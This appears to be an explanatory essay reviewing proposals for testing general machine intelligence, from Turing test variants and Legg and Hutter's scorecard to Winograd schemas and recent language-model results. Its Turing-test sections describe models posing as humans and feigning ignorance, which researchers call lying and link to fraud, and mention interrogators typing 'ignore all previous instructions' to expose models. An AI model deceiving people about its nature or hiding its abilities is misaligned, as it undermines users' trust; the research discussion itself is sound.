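# How proposals from 1999–2012 for measuring general machine intelligence held up

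## What was proposed, and how capable systems actually arrived

Researchers in artificial intelligence have never agreed on a test of general intelligence, the ability to do well at many different tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Between about 1999 and 2012, a fairly small number of them proposed tests, ranging from a mathematical formula to a virtual preschool. Nearly all of these proposals were made before deep learning became the dominant approach in the field, so the researchers were designing tests for machines that did not yet exist.

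Their main complaint was that existing systems were too narrow. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in early 2011, but neither could do anything else. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), a roadmap that grew out of a 2009 workshop, Adams, Arel and colleagues pointed out that adapting Watson's technology to insurance or call-centre work would take significant reprogramming and require people to score a good deal of data. They compared this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task. The first requirement on their list for a general system was that it handle new tasks without reprogramming.

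Success at a single task had also proved poor evidence of general intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter recalled that people once regarded memory and calculation as hallmarks of human intelligence, until both proved trivial for machines, and that chess could be played well largely through brute-force search. In a shorter companion survey, *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), they complained that few of their colleagues knew of alternatives to the Turing test, and argued that a science that neglects its basic definitions and measurements has no foundation. Adams and colleagues had a more practical concern, that research groups could not compare their results without a common framework.

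### The eight proposals

In four of the eight proposals, a machine's score depends on the answers it gives. Stricter versions of the Turing test added harder questioning or physical abilities to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if judges conversing with it by text cannot tell it from a person. The Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque proposed in 2011, consists of multiple-choice questions about what a pronoun refers to, worded so that the answer depends on common sense. Matthew Mahoney suggested in 1999 measuring how far a program can compress text, since a program that predicts text well can store it in less space. Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski argued in 2003 for giving machines the intelligence tests that psychologists give to people, and other researchers proposed school examinations.

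In the remaining four proposals, the machine has to act. The machine, called an agent, chooses actions, and its environment returns observations and rewards. Universal intelligence, a formula by Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg (later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind), adds up an agent's expected rewards over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. Advocates of learning environments modelled on childhood wanted to put an agent in a virtual or robotic preschool and see whether it learned what small children learn. Designers of game-playing tests gave a single program many games that nobody had specially prepared it for. In 2005, Nils Nilsson proposed counting how many paid jobs a machine could learn to do. Challenges such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen apply a similar standard to household tasks.

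These researchers did not all mean the same thing by a pass. Bringsjord and Schimanski made a sufficiency claim, that any machine passing a given test must have general intelligence. They counted an agent as intelligent only if it did very well on every established test of human intelligence, and held that doing so was enough. Nilsson argued the converse, that real human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay, and Adams and colleagues adopted this passage as their own goal. A machine workforce would not have to be generally intelligent, because engineers might build a separate special-purpose system for every job. Nilsson recognized this and argued for general-purpose systems that could learn the jobs by being taught.

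### The 2007 scorecard

Legg and Hutter ended their survey by grading eleven tests and definitions on twelve properties. A *valid* test measures intelligence itself, rather than a related quantity or only part of it. An *informative* test gives a number, or a set of numbers, that allows comparison. A test has a *wide range* if it covers everything from very low to superhuman intelligence, and it is *general* if testers can apply it to anything from a fly to a learning algorithm. A *dynamic* test directly accounts for learning and adaptation over time. An *unbiased* test favours no culture or species, and a *fundamental* one will not need revision when technology changes. A *formal* test is specified too precisely to be misread, and an *objective* one does not rely on the opinions of human judges. The last three properties are *fully defined*, *universal* (not centred on human beings) and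 *practical* (quick and automatic to run).

The marks were "yes", "debatable", "no" and "unknown". Four of the twelve columns appear below. Legg and Hutter did not add up their marks, so the totals on the right are a simple count.

| Proposal | Valid | General | Dynamic | Practical | "Yes" marks out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | debatable | no | debatable | debatable | 0 |
| Total Turing test | debatable | no | debatable | no | 0 |
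| Inverted Turing test | debatable | no | debatable | debatable | 0 |
| Toddler Turing test | debatable | no | debatable | debatable | 0 |
| Linguistic complexity | debatable | no | no | debatable | 1 |
| Text compression | debatable | debatable | no | yes | 6 |
| Turing Ratio | debatable | yes | unknown | unknown | 3 |
| Psychometric AI | yes | yes | unknown | debatable | 3 |
| Smith's test | debatable | debatable | no | debatable | 5 |
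| C-Test | debatable | debatable | no | yes | 9 |
| Universal intelligence | yes | yes | yes | no | 11 |

The Turing test gets "debatable" on four criteria, "no" on eight and "yes" on none. Universal intelligence gets "yes" on everything except practicality, because the weights in its formula depend on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen reference machine, and no procedure can compute that length in general. The runner-up, José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, uses a computable substitute. Test-takers give the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and each item has a calculated complexity. People have taken the test with sensible results. It gets a "no" under "dynamic" because the test-taker's answers don't affect the environment.

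Legg and Hutter scored their own definition of intelligence alongside rival proposals. They said that they had tried to be fair and that readers would dispute some of the scores, most of which look defensible. Their choice of criteria favored their definition more than the scores did, because an equation is almost by construction formal, objective, fully defined and free from human bias, and a conversation cannot be. Still, no proposal received a clear "yes" for both validity and practicality, and that finding owes little to their interest in the outcome. The tests that anyone could run were of doubtful validity, and nobody could run the definition that Legg and Hutter thought valid.

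Two other properties have no column of their own, although Legg and Hutter described them earlier in the same paper as things psychologists ask of a test for people. Someone who retakes the test shortly afterwards should not do significantly better, and the score should predict something outside the test, such as later success at school. Both properties became pressing once machines could study the test questions in advance, and could score well on a test without being of much use elsewhere.

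The scorecard also does not cover all eight proposals. It predates the Winograd Schema Challenge and omits paid work. Its closest entry to unfamiliar games is the Turing Ratio, which rates programs against one another across many tasks, much as chess federations rate players. In place of the childhood approach, it includes the toddler Turing test, which the designers at IBM's Joshua Blue project had not yet finished specifying.

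### How capable systems arrived

Machines later did well on many of these tests, but they were built in a way that few of the proposers had planned for. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, by a wide margin. Their entry was a deep neural network, a program made of many layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs are right, so nobody had to write rules for telling a leopard from a cheetah. Within a few years most of the field had moved to the same approach.

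Researchers then applied it to text. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, it learns to predict a vast collection of text or other data. People can then prompt it or train it further to do tasks. By 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could attempt translation, arithmetic or general-knowledge questions when its prompt contained a description of the task or a few examples. The results were often poor, but a user could switch the system from one task to another by typing, without reprogramming it, which was not possible with Deep Blue or Watson.

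Pretraining also introduced the problem of contamination, which hardly arises with a chess computer. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. A model trained on much of the public internet has quite possibly been trained on a test's questions and answers.

A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as doing what someone asks. Developers closed much of that gap with instruction tuning, which trains the model further on examples of requests and good responses. They often also trained it on people's ratings of its answers. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made models trained this way familiar to the public.

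The next step used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions rather than from examples of correct answers. From about 2024, developers applied it on a large scale to tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programs that must pass tests. Models trained this way work through long intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes significant recent gains to techniques that let systems use more computing power on such steps, alongside the continued growth of the models. Developers also gave models tools, such as a web browser and a command line, and ran them in a loop in which the model acts, reads the result and chooses its next action. By then, language models had become agents in the older sense of systems that act in an environment and receive feedback from it.

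AI has progressed fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that show a speed-up are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to verify.

In late 2026, models have wide but rather uneven abilities. The evaluation group METR measures them by the 50% time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task, in the time people typically need for it, that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best figure was about an hour. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November,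 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

Models have done less well at work that calls for judgment. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models their own organisation's ordinary work. The best two met 65% of the standards the organisation applies to its employees, and did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

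### Four questions for every proposal

A proposal from 2005 may have been right about what matters but wrong about what passing its test would prove. We therefore judge each proposal on four separate questions instead of giving it a single verdict.

One criterion is whether the proposer identified an ability that matters. This is close to what Legg and Hutter meant by validity, but judged in hindsight. A proposal meets the criterion if the ability proved useful in systems that have it and researchers kept trying to measure it after the original test fell out of use.

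Claims that passing a test was sufficient evidence of general intelligence can be checked against whether the systems that passed were as general as the test's authors expected. Legg and Hutter described how an intelligence test could fail: a machine assembled from separate algorithms for shape patterns, number sequences and verbal analogies might earn a respectable IQ and be "next to useless" at everything else. In 2007 this was a thought experiment, and only machines that passed could settle it. Where an author claimed less than sufficiency, it is fair to judge the results only against what that author did claim.

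One criterion for a proposed test is whether it ranked systems sensibly as they improved. A pass-or-fail test gives little help while every machine fails, which was one of Legg and Hutter's objections to the Turing test. Graded scores help only if higher scores go with greater general ability. There is some evidence for this in people. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the single statistical factor that accounts for much of this correlation the general factor. Test designers could not assume that machines would show the same pattern.

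Each proposal can be judged by whether it could be run and whether it still separates systems. Some never became a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Others did but later became saturated, meaning that the best systems scored so high that the benchmark no longer separated them. Problems begin before scores reach the maximum. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's software tasks were nearly saturated in March 2026. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

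## Conversation tests: the Turing test and its stricter versions

Alan Turing based his 1950 test on a parlour game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions from an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often if a machine took the man's place. Most people who have run the test since have used a simpler version, in which a machine and a person both claim to be human and the interrogator has to pick the person. If interrogators cannot do so reliably, the machine passes.

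Turing never fixed the length of a game, but he predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of making the correct identification after five minutes of questioning. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that this was only a forecast and that some later organisers mistook it for a pass mark.

The longest-running attempt to hold the test was the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots from 1991 to 2019. The best entry each year won a bronze medal and several thousand dollars regardless of its quality, so the list of winners doesn't show whether chatbots were improving. A program that fooled half the judges in the three-player game would have won a silver medal and $25,000. The gold medal and $100,000 were for passing the Total Turing Test, in which the machine also needs a robot body. According to Temtsin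 and colleagues, the organisers tried games of 5 to 25 minutes, and no program ever earned silver or gold.

In 2014, the organisers of an event marking sixty years since Turing's death announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, based on the 70% figure. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more forgiving of its limited conversation. The toddler Turing test would at least have made this lower standard explicit.

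### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on technology, and Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, had by then agreed on a much harder test. In 2002 Kurzweil bet Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The rules, which Kurzweil (2002) set out in *A wager on the Turing test*, include the claim that a computer has demonstrated human-level intelligence if the judges cannot reliably tell it from a human.

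A committee of three people chooses three judges and three human foils, who must be strangers to the judges. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text, spending two hours with each, for a total of 24 hours across the three judges. The candidates may invent their life histories. Each judge then labels every candidate human or machine and ranks the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must fool at least two of the three judges, and its median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two of the foils.

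The ranking rule is stricter than it looks. If a machine were so convincing that each judge could only rank the four candidates at random, it would meet the rule in only 9 of 16 trials (about 56%), because any candidate, human or not, will often be ranked near the bottom by chance. Kurzweil calls for at least three trials in a session but does not specify how many the computer has to win.

Kurzweil did not claim the $20,000 stake after the Goostman announcement. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the chatbot lacking, posted a transcript, and expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed. The bet was still open in October 2025, when the forecast on the website Metaculus was an 85% chance of a pass in time. Barnett (2020) had posted the question there as *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. No official session appears to have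 taken place since October 2025.

### What happened when language models played

The strongest evidence that a program has passed the Turing test comes from the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who released their results as a preprint in 2025 and published them with additional, longer games in *PNAS* in May 2026. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), they analysed 1,023 games with a five-minute limit, played by 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and a program in side-by-side windows, then had to choose the human. The median conversation was eight messages long.

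Jones and Bergen prompted every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background, such as recent news. In some games the prompt also described a persona, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They also entered ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent.

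The table shows the percentage of games in which the interrogator mistook the program for the human. A program indistinguishable from a person would score about 50%.

| Program | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 | 56 |
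| LLaMA-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 | – |

The persona made the difference between a pass and a fail. With it, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games. Without it, they did so in only 36%, and among the students neither GPT-4.5 nor LLaMA did significantly better than ELIZA. Jones and Bergen argue that a pass with a persona still counts, because every program needs some instructions and a model with none would admit to being an AI. That seems fair, but the models without the persona already knew that they were in a Turing test and had to seem human, and they could not work out how. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen likewise distinguishes between being able to appear human and being able to work out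 what that takes.

The fifteen-minute games addressed the worry that five minutes is too short. In these, 205 new Prolific participants played 396 games, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Both language models passed again. Only LLaMA played both lengths with the same persona and the same kind of interrogator, and its score fell from 65% to 56% in the longer games. A drop of that size could easily be due to chance, but it leaves open whether interrogators would identify machines more often in hour-long games.

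Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result. In 37 games with no time limit at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, only one interrogator took GPT-4-Turbo for the human. They also ran 37 games of Turing's original version, in which a man imitates a woman, because Turing had proposed comparing the machine's success with the man's. Interrogators were right in only 16 of those games, so the men fooled them far more often than the model did.

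Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain the passes that others have reported. Their own data do little to support this. The length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator got it right, although interrogators made only one mistake in the computer games, so there was hardly anything to predict. The model and its prompt more likely explain the different results. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023 and was told to use formal language, write no more than two sentences and seldom ask a question back. Jones and Bergen's interrogators also did well against GPT-4o, a later model that played without the persona, identifying the real person in 79% of those games.

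In Finland, a newer model passed without a time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had predicted that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail, because models train on relatively little Finnish and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from formal Finnish. Over 36 games, the judges identified the human correctly 17 times and wrongly 16 times, and were undecided in the other 3. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but the questioning was less thorough than that suggests, because each participant judged one game while answering questions in another and asked only about five questions on average.

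The Finnish model also wrote its own persona. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to it, asked for a suitable prompt, and used its suggestion, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. This weakens Bergen's point about figuring out what to do, at least for newer models, though somebody still had to ask for the prompt. The added instruction may also have helped the model, because judges could no longer use answer length as a clue.

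### Passing as a failure to find a difference

Most scientific experiments succeed by finding a difference, but a machine passes a Turing test when interrogators do no better than guessing. Anything that makes the test less sensitive, such as bored interrogators or too few games, therefore helps the machine.

The Finnish result illustrates the problem with running few games. Judges were right in 17 of the 33 verdicts they were willing to give, or about half, but with so few verdicts, this is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 34% to 69%. If Finnish judges could in fact pick out the human 65% of the time, a study of this size would fail to detect this about two times in three. Segersven and Henttonen met the criterion they had registered in advance, but their result rules out only a large advantage for the judges.

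Jones and Bergen had better protection against inattentive interrogators. Their interrogators reliably beat ELIZA, so they were not all guessing, and GPT-4.5 scored significantly above 50% in both groups, which inattention cannot produce. But if interrogators choose the machine as the human 73% of the time, they have detected some difference between it and the person and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Somebody who reversed all their verdicts would be right in 73% of games. GPT-4.5 passed in Turing's sense, because the interrogators were wrong often enough, but it was distinguishable from the people it played against.

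One remedy is to fix in advance how much of an advantage the judge may have. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, borrow such a definition from cryptography. In their version a judge faces either the real target or an imitator, with equal probability, and the imitator passes if

Pr[judge is right] ≤ 1/2 + ε

where ε (epsilon) is a small margin. An experimenter who takes this seriously has to show that accuracy lies below the limit, and cannot rely on having failed to show that it lies above 50%. With ε set at 0.1, the limit would be 60%. The Finnish data would not establish a pass, because they allow for accuracy as high as 69%. Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games would, since interrogators were right in 44% of about 150 games against LLaMA and in 41% of about 150 against GPT-5.

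### What the judges responded to

Long before language models, critics complained that the Turing test would reward a machine for hiding what it can do. A person cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers in a second, so a machine must not do so either if it is to pass. Experiments support the complaint. Jones and Bergen sorted the reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts, and a witness's lack of knowledge was among the reasons most often attached to correct ones. In those cases, the witness who didn't know something that any AI should know was the person. The prompt that ChatGPT 5.2 wrote for the Finnish games stated that the model's aim was not to appear intelligent or helpful. Temtsin and colleagues note that an earlier two-player study instructed its models to be bad at mathematics. Goostman's designers had similarly presented their chatbot as a child.

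Feigning ignorance well takes some skill, because the machine needs a fair idea of what ordinary people know. This skill is worrying, though much narrower than general intelligence. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models", and he and Bergen point to fraud and political persuasion as likely uses for systems that are good at it. Hector Levesque designed the Winograd schemas partly to prevent the evasions that the Turing test encourages.

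Results also depend on the judge. The students in San Diego caught every program more often than the Prolific participants did, perhaps because they could ask one another about campus life. In Finland, judges took colloquial language as a sign of a human author in 23 of their question-by-question assessments. They were right in only 2 and wrong in 15, because the colloquial answers usually came from the model. The judges were fluent in Finnish, but their idea of how well a model could write it was outdated.

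It is less clear whether familiarity with AI helps judges. Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect. In a test of spoken conversation, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Human or Machine?* that the participants most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time and the least familiar 64.2%. Those participants listened to recorded dialogues of up to about a minute and asked no questions, so the two results are hard to compare. If familiarity does help, an unchanged system could pass one year and fail the next because judges had become more familiar with AI.

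ELIZA's score supports the same conclusion. Interrogators chose this very simple program as the human in 23% of the five-minute games, and some said it was sarcastic or too rude to be an AI. They were comparing each witness with their own idea of an AI, which by 2025 was a polite assistant, whereas in the 1960s nobody would have taken courtesy as a sign of a machine.

This suggests that the test now measures how human a machine seems, and Jones and Bergen largely agree. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The scores have little to do with the programs' general ability. GPT-4o can write software and answer questions on almost any subject, yet without a persona it did no better than ELIZA. In the fifteen-minute games, GPT-5 scored 59% and LLaMA-3.1, a far less capable model from 2024, scored 56%, so the test is not much use for tracking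 progress.

Results from the spoken test are similar. None of the nine systems that Li and colleagues tested came close to passing. In judgments collected up to September 2025, listeners took them for human between 7% and 31% of the time. The systems were nearly as good as people at staying coherent and remembering what had been said, but their flat rhythm, misplaced stress and lack of hesitations and breaths made them recognizable as machines. The presence or absence of these flaws is weak evidence about a system's intelligence. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell wrote in *Science*, as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges*, that sounding fluent, like playing chess, is "not conclusive proof of general intelligence".

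Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks cannot fully explain the passes. In the three-player game a program has to seem more human than a real person about half the time, and they doubt that slang alone could achieve this. The Finnish games make this argument look weak. If judges rely on a surface cue, a model that displays it can beat a real person who happens to write carefully. Nobody had told the human witnesses to use slang, and Jones and Bergen concede that people given the same instructions as GPT-4.5 might have matched it.

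### The case for an interactive test

Jones and Bergen's better argument is that the Turing test is "inherently flexible, interactive, and adversarial". Contamination can inflate a model's score on a fixed benchmark, but an interrogator can invent a question on the spot, follow up an odd answer and keep pressing on a weakness. These are real advantages, and few of the other proposals from this period share them.

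Most interrogators made little use of the format's advantages. Those who did best said something bizarre or typed commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few tried this. These interrogators may also have been better at the game in other ways. Asking about the weather or being in love gives up the format's main advantage, because people have written so much about these subjects and the models have trained on what they wrote.

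Mitropolsky and colleagues had nine language models play imitation games in which one model pretends to be another and the imitated model is the judge. The judge might have to decide whether it is talking to a copy of itself or to a rival company's model imitating it. Some judges relied on style, but they also set logic and science problems, more often than human interrogators do. The scores put the models in tiers broadly consistent with standard benchmarks, although nobody had written any test questions. An imitation game can therefore rank systems by something like ability if the judges test for ability.

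The test still partly measures resemblance. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove this with a simple example in which a model stores a secret password and asks for it. An imitator that has had no access to the model will fail, however capable it is. They allow for this by letting the imitator question an instance of its target beforehand. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a recent article in *Science* calls for evaluating AI without asking whether a system can imitate, match or replace a person.

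### Originality and the Lovelace test

Two proposals from the early 2000s kept human judgment but moved away from small talk. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci took up Ada Lovelace's 1843 objection that a computing machine cannot originate anything, and proposed a test that a machine could pass only by creating something of its own. The machine must produce an output through a process it can repeat, which rules out a hardware fluke. Its designers, and anyone else with their knowledge and resources, must be unable to explain the output by appealing to the machine's architecture, stored knowledge and basic functions.

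This made sense for the programs of the time. Bringsjord and Ferrucci had built a story-writing program called BRUTUS, and they could trace its stories to the structures and rules they had put into it. Nobody can do this for a large neural network, whose developers usually cannot explain in terms a person could follow why it produced one sentence rather than another.

Whether such a network passes depends on what counts as an explanation. If the designers have to give reasons that people can understand, almost any large network passes, including one that mislabels a leopard as a sofa. If tracing the calculation is enough, no network passes, because the designers have every number and can rerun every step. Neither reading separates an original system from one that is merely opaque. A network that passed could later fail without changing, if researchers found a better way to interpret it. Bringsjord,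 Bello and Ferrucci were right that originality matters, but they tied it to the designers' inability to explain their system, which turned out to be very common.

### Expert judges and the Feigenbaum test

Edward Feigenbaum was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to problems in a single field. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), he proposed a version of the Turing test in which the judge is a leading scientist and the computer competes against another leading scientist from the same field. The judge sets problems, asks for explanations and theories as one would with a colleague, and then identifies which player is the computer. Feigenbaum wanted to test the quality of a machine's reasoning separately from its command of everyday conversation, and his version removes slang and small talk. It also removes most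 of the advantage of pretending to be less capable, because the computer must imitate an expert.

However, a computer could fail Feigenbaum's test by being better than the expert it plays against. If it proved a theorem that experts had failed to prove for decades, the judge would know at once which player was the computer. To pass, it would have to hold back, as in the ordinary Turing test. It makes more sense to ask the judge whether the computer's work is at least as good as the expert's. Nobody seems to have played the game in either form.

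Expert judges are least necessary in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof line by line. They matter more when there is no other way to tell whether the work is good. METR's staff acted as expert judges when they assessed evaluation designs written by models. They found none of the designs useful, and they didn't need to guess who had written them.

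## The Winograd Schema Challenge: pronouns as a test of common sense

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed his pronoun questions in 2011 as a replacement for the Turing test. A program that doesn't understand a question in conversation can make a joke or change the subject, but it can't do either when it has to answer a multiple-choice question. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern expanded the proposal in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012).

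### How a schema works

The best-known question concerns a trophy that won't go into a brown suitcase "because it's too big". Asked which object is too big, almost everyone says the trophy. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help with either version, because "it" could refer to either object. The reader has to know that things don't fit when they are too big or the container is too small.

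A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. The name comes from Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis contained a pair about councillors who refused demonstrators a permit. In one version the reason is that "they" feared violence, and in the other that "they" advocated it.

Contestants get one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the noun that comes first, or the one that people write about more often, would give the same answer to both sentences of a pair and be right about only one. Its expected score is therefore 50%, the same as for guessing. To do better, a program has to respond to the word that changed.

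Levesque and colleagues set some further conditions:

- The answer must be obvious to people, ideally so obvious that they don't notice the ambiguity. If Frank was pleased when Bill said that "he" had won, either man could be the winner, so that sentence fails.
- The pronoun must suit both nouns, which might be two women, two objects or two groups.
- The changed word must make sense with either noun. A sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant fails, because pills cannot be pregnant.
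- The schema must be "Google-proof", meaning that word associations in a large collection of text don't give away the answer. In a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus, "fast" points to the racecar, so Levesque and colleagues changed the racecar to a delivery truck.

### The sufficiency claim

Levesque argued in 2011 that such a test would be easy to mark and hard to cheat. In their 2012 paper, he and his colleagues gave a strong and a weak version of what passing would show. The strong version is that anything that answers a series of these questions correctly is, with very high probability, "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". The weak version is that the machine is behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in people. They preferred the weak version because, like Turing, they wanted to avoid arguing about whether the machine really thinks.

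Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern considered it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of "feared" and "advocated" could switch the answer from the councillors to the demonstrators. They expected a successful program to need explicit knowledge of space, time, emotions and social life, although contestants were free to try statistical methods.

The claim also depended on the answers not being on the web. Levesque and colleagues planned to keep the test questions hidden, but they put more than 100 other schemas online as examples, and researchers later used this public collection as the test.

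### From guessing to 90%

Interest in the challenge grew after the Eugene Goostman announcement in 2014, according to the website Commonsense Reasoning. In July 2016 the organisers held a competition at IJCAI, a major AI conference, and offered $25,000 for a program that scored at least 90% and came within five points of human performance.

Schemas had turned out to be hard to write, so the first round used 60 ordinary, unpaired pronoun problems, mostly from published books and articles. The organisers had tested a larger pool of material on 21 people, who gave the intended answer 91% of the time (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*). They kept the questions on which people reliably agreed.

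Four teams entered six programs in the only competition ever held. In *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz give the best score as 58%, by two programs from Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China. No program had scored above 48% until the organisers fixed a punctuation problem in the input file. Random guessing on 60 two-way questions would give a score of at least 58% about one time in eight. The competition never used real Winograd schemas, because they were reserved for the second round and nobody qualified for it.

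Three years later, several systems had passed 90% on the public schemas, as Kocijan, Davis and colleagues recount in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023). The improvement came from language models. In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and let a language model decide which version was more probable. In the most successful form of this method, the score of a candidate *c* is

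score(*c*) = Σ log P(word | all earlier words, with *c* in place of the pronoun)

where the sum covers only the words after *c*. For the trophy sentence, the program compares how well "is too big" follows "because the trophy" and "because the suitcase". The model needs no training on pronoun problems.

Other researchers did train their models on such problems. In May 2019, Vid Kocijan reached 72.5% with Google's language model BERT. In November, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI reached 90.1% with a similar model, RoBERTa. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 273 sentences from the public collection and on WinoGrande, a larger set that Sakaguchi's group built.

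| System | Year | Trained on pronoun problems? | Original schemas | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and Le's models | 2018 | no | 63.7 | – |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | no | 70.7 | – |
| BERT (Kocijan) | 2019 | yes | 72.5 | – |
| RoBERTa (Sakaguchi) | 2019 | yes | 90.1 | 79.1 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | no | 88.3 | 77.7 |
| UNICORN | 2021 | yes | – | 91.3 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | not disclosed | – | 87.5 |

People score about 92% on the original schemas and 94% on WinoGrande.

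### WinoGrande and its filter

Sakaguchi's group built WinoGrande because they believed that systems were approaching human scores without having common sense. They paid crowd workers to write roughly 44,000 questions, and gave them random topics from WikiHow, a how-to website, to keep the questions varied.

An algorithm then removed questions that contained statistical shortcuts. It used RoBERTa to turn each question into a list of numbers and trained many simple classifiers, each on a random part of the collection, to predict the answers from those numbers alone. Questions that more than three quarters of the classifiers got right probably contained a shortcut. Of these, the algorithm discarded the ones that the classifiers got right most often, and it repeated the process until 12,282 questions remained.

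The filter often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining questions had no partner, which weakens the protection that pairing gave the original schemas. They also found questions that can still be answered from word associations, such as one that links anxiety with "terrible nerves". Another includes the phrases "round tables" and "square tablecloths" just before the reader has to decide whether the tables or the tablecloths were square.

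WinoGrande delayed human-level scores by less than two years. It also helped to defeat the older test, because RoBERTa scored 90.1% on the original schemas after Sakaguchi's group trained it on WinoGrande.

### Explaining the defeat

Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped create the challenge, and Kocijan, who had helped beat it, wrote a post-mortem with Thomas Lukasiewicz and Gary Marcus. They concluded that success on the schemas had shown neither common sense nor intelligence. They gave several explanations, some more convincing than others.

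Other researchers had found that 37 of the 273 questions were flawed because simple word associations were enough to answer them. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs far more often than trees. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%. To reach 90.1%, RoBERTa must have answered at least 89% of the other questions correctly. Unless many of those contain subtler word associations, flawed questions explain little of its success.

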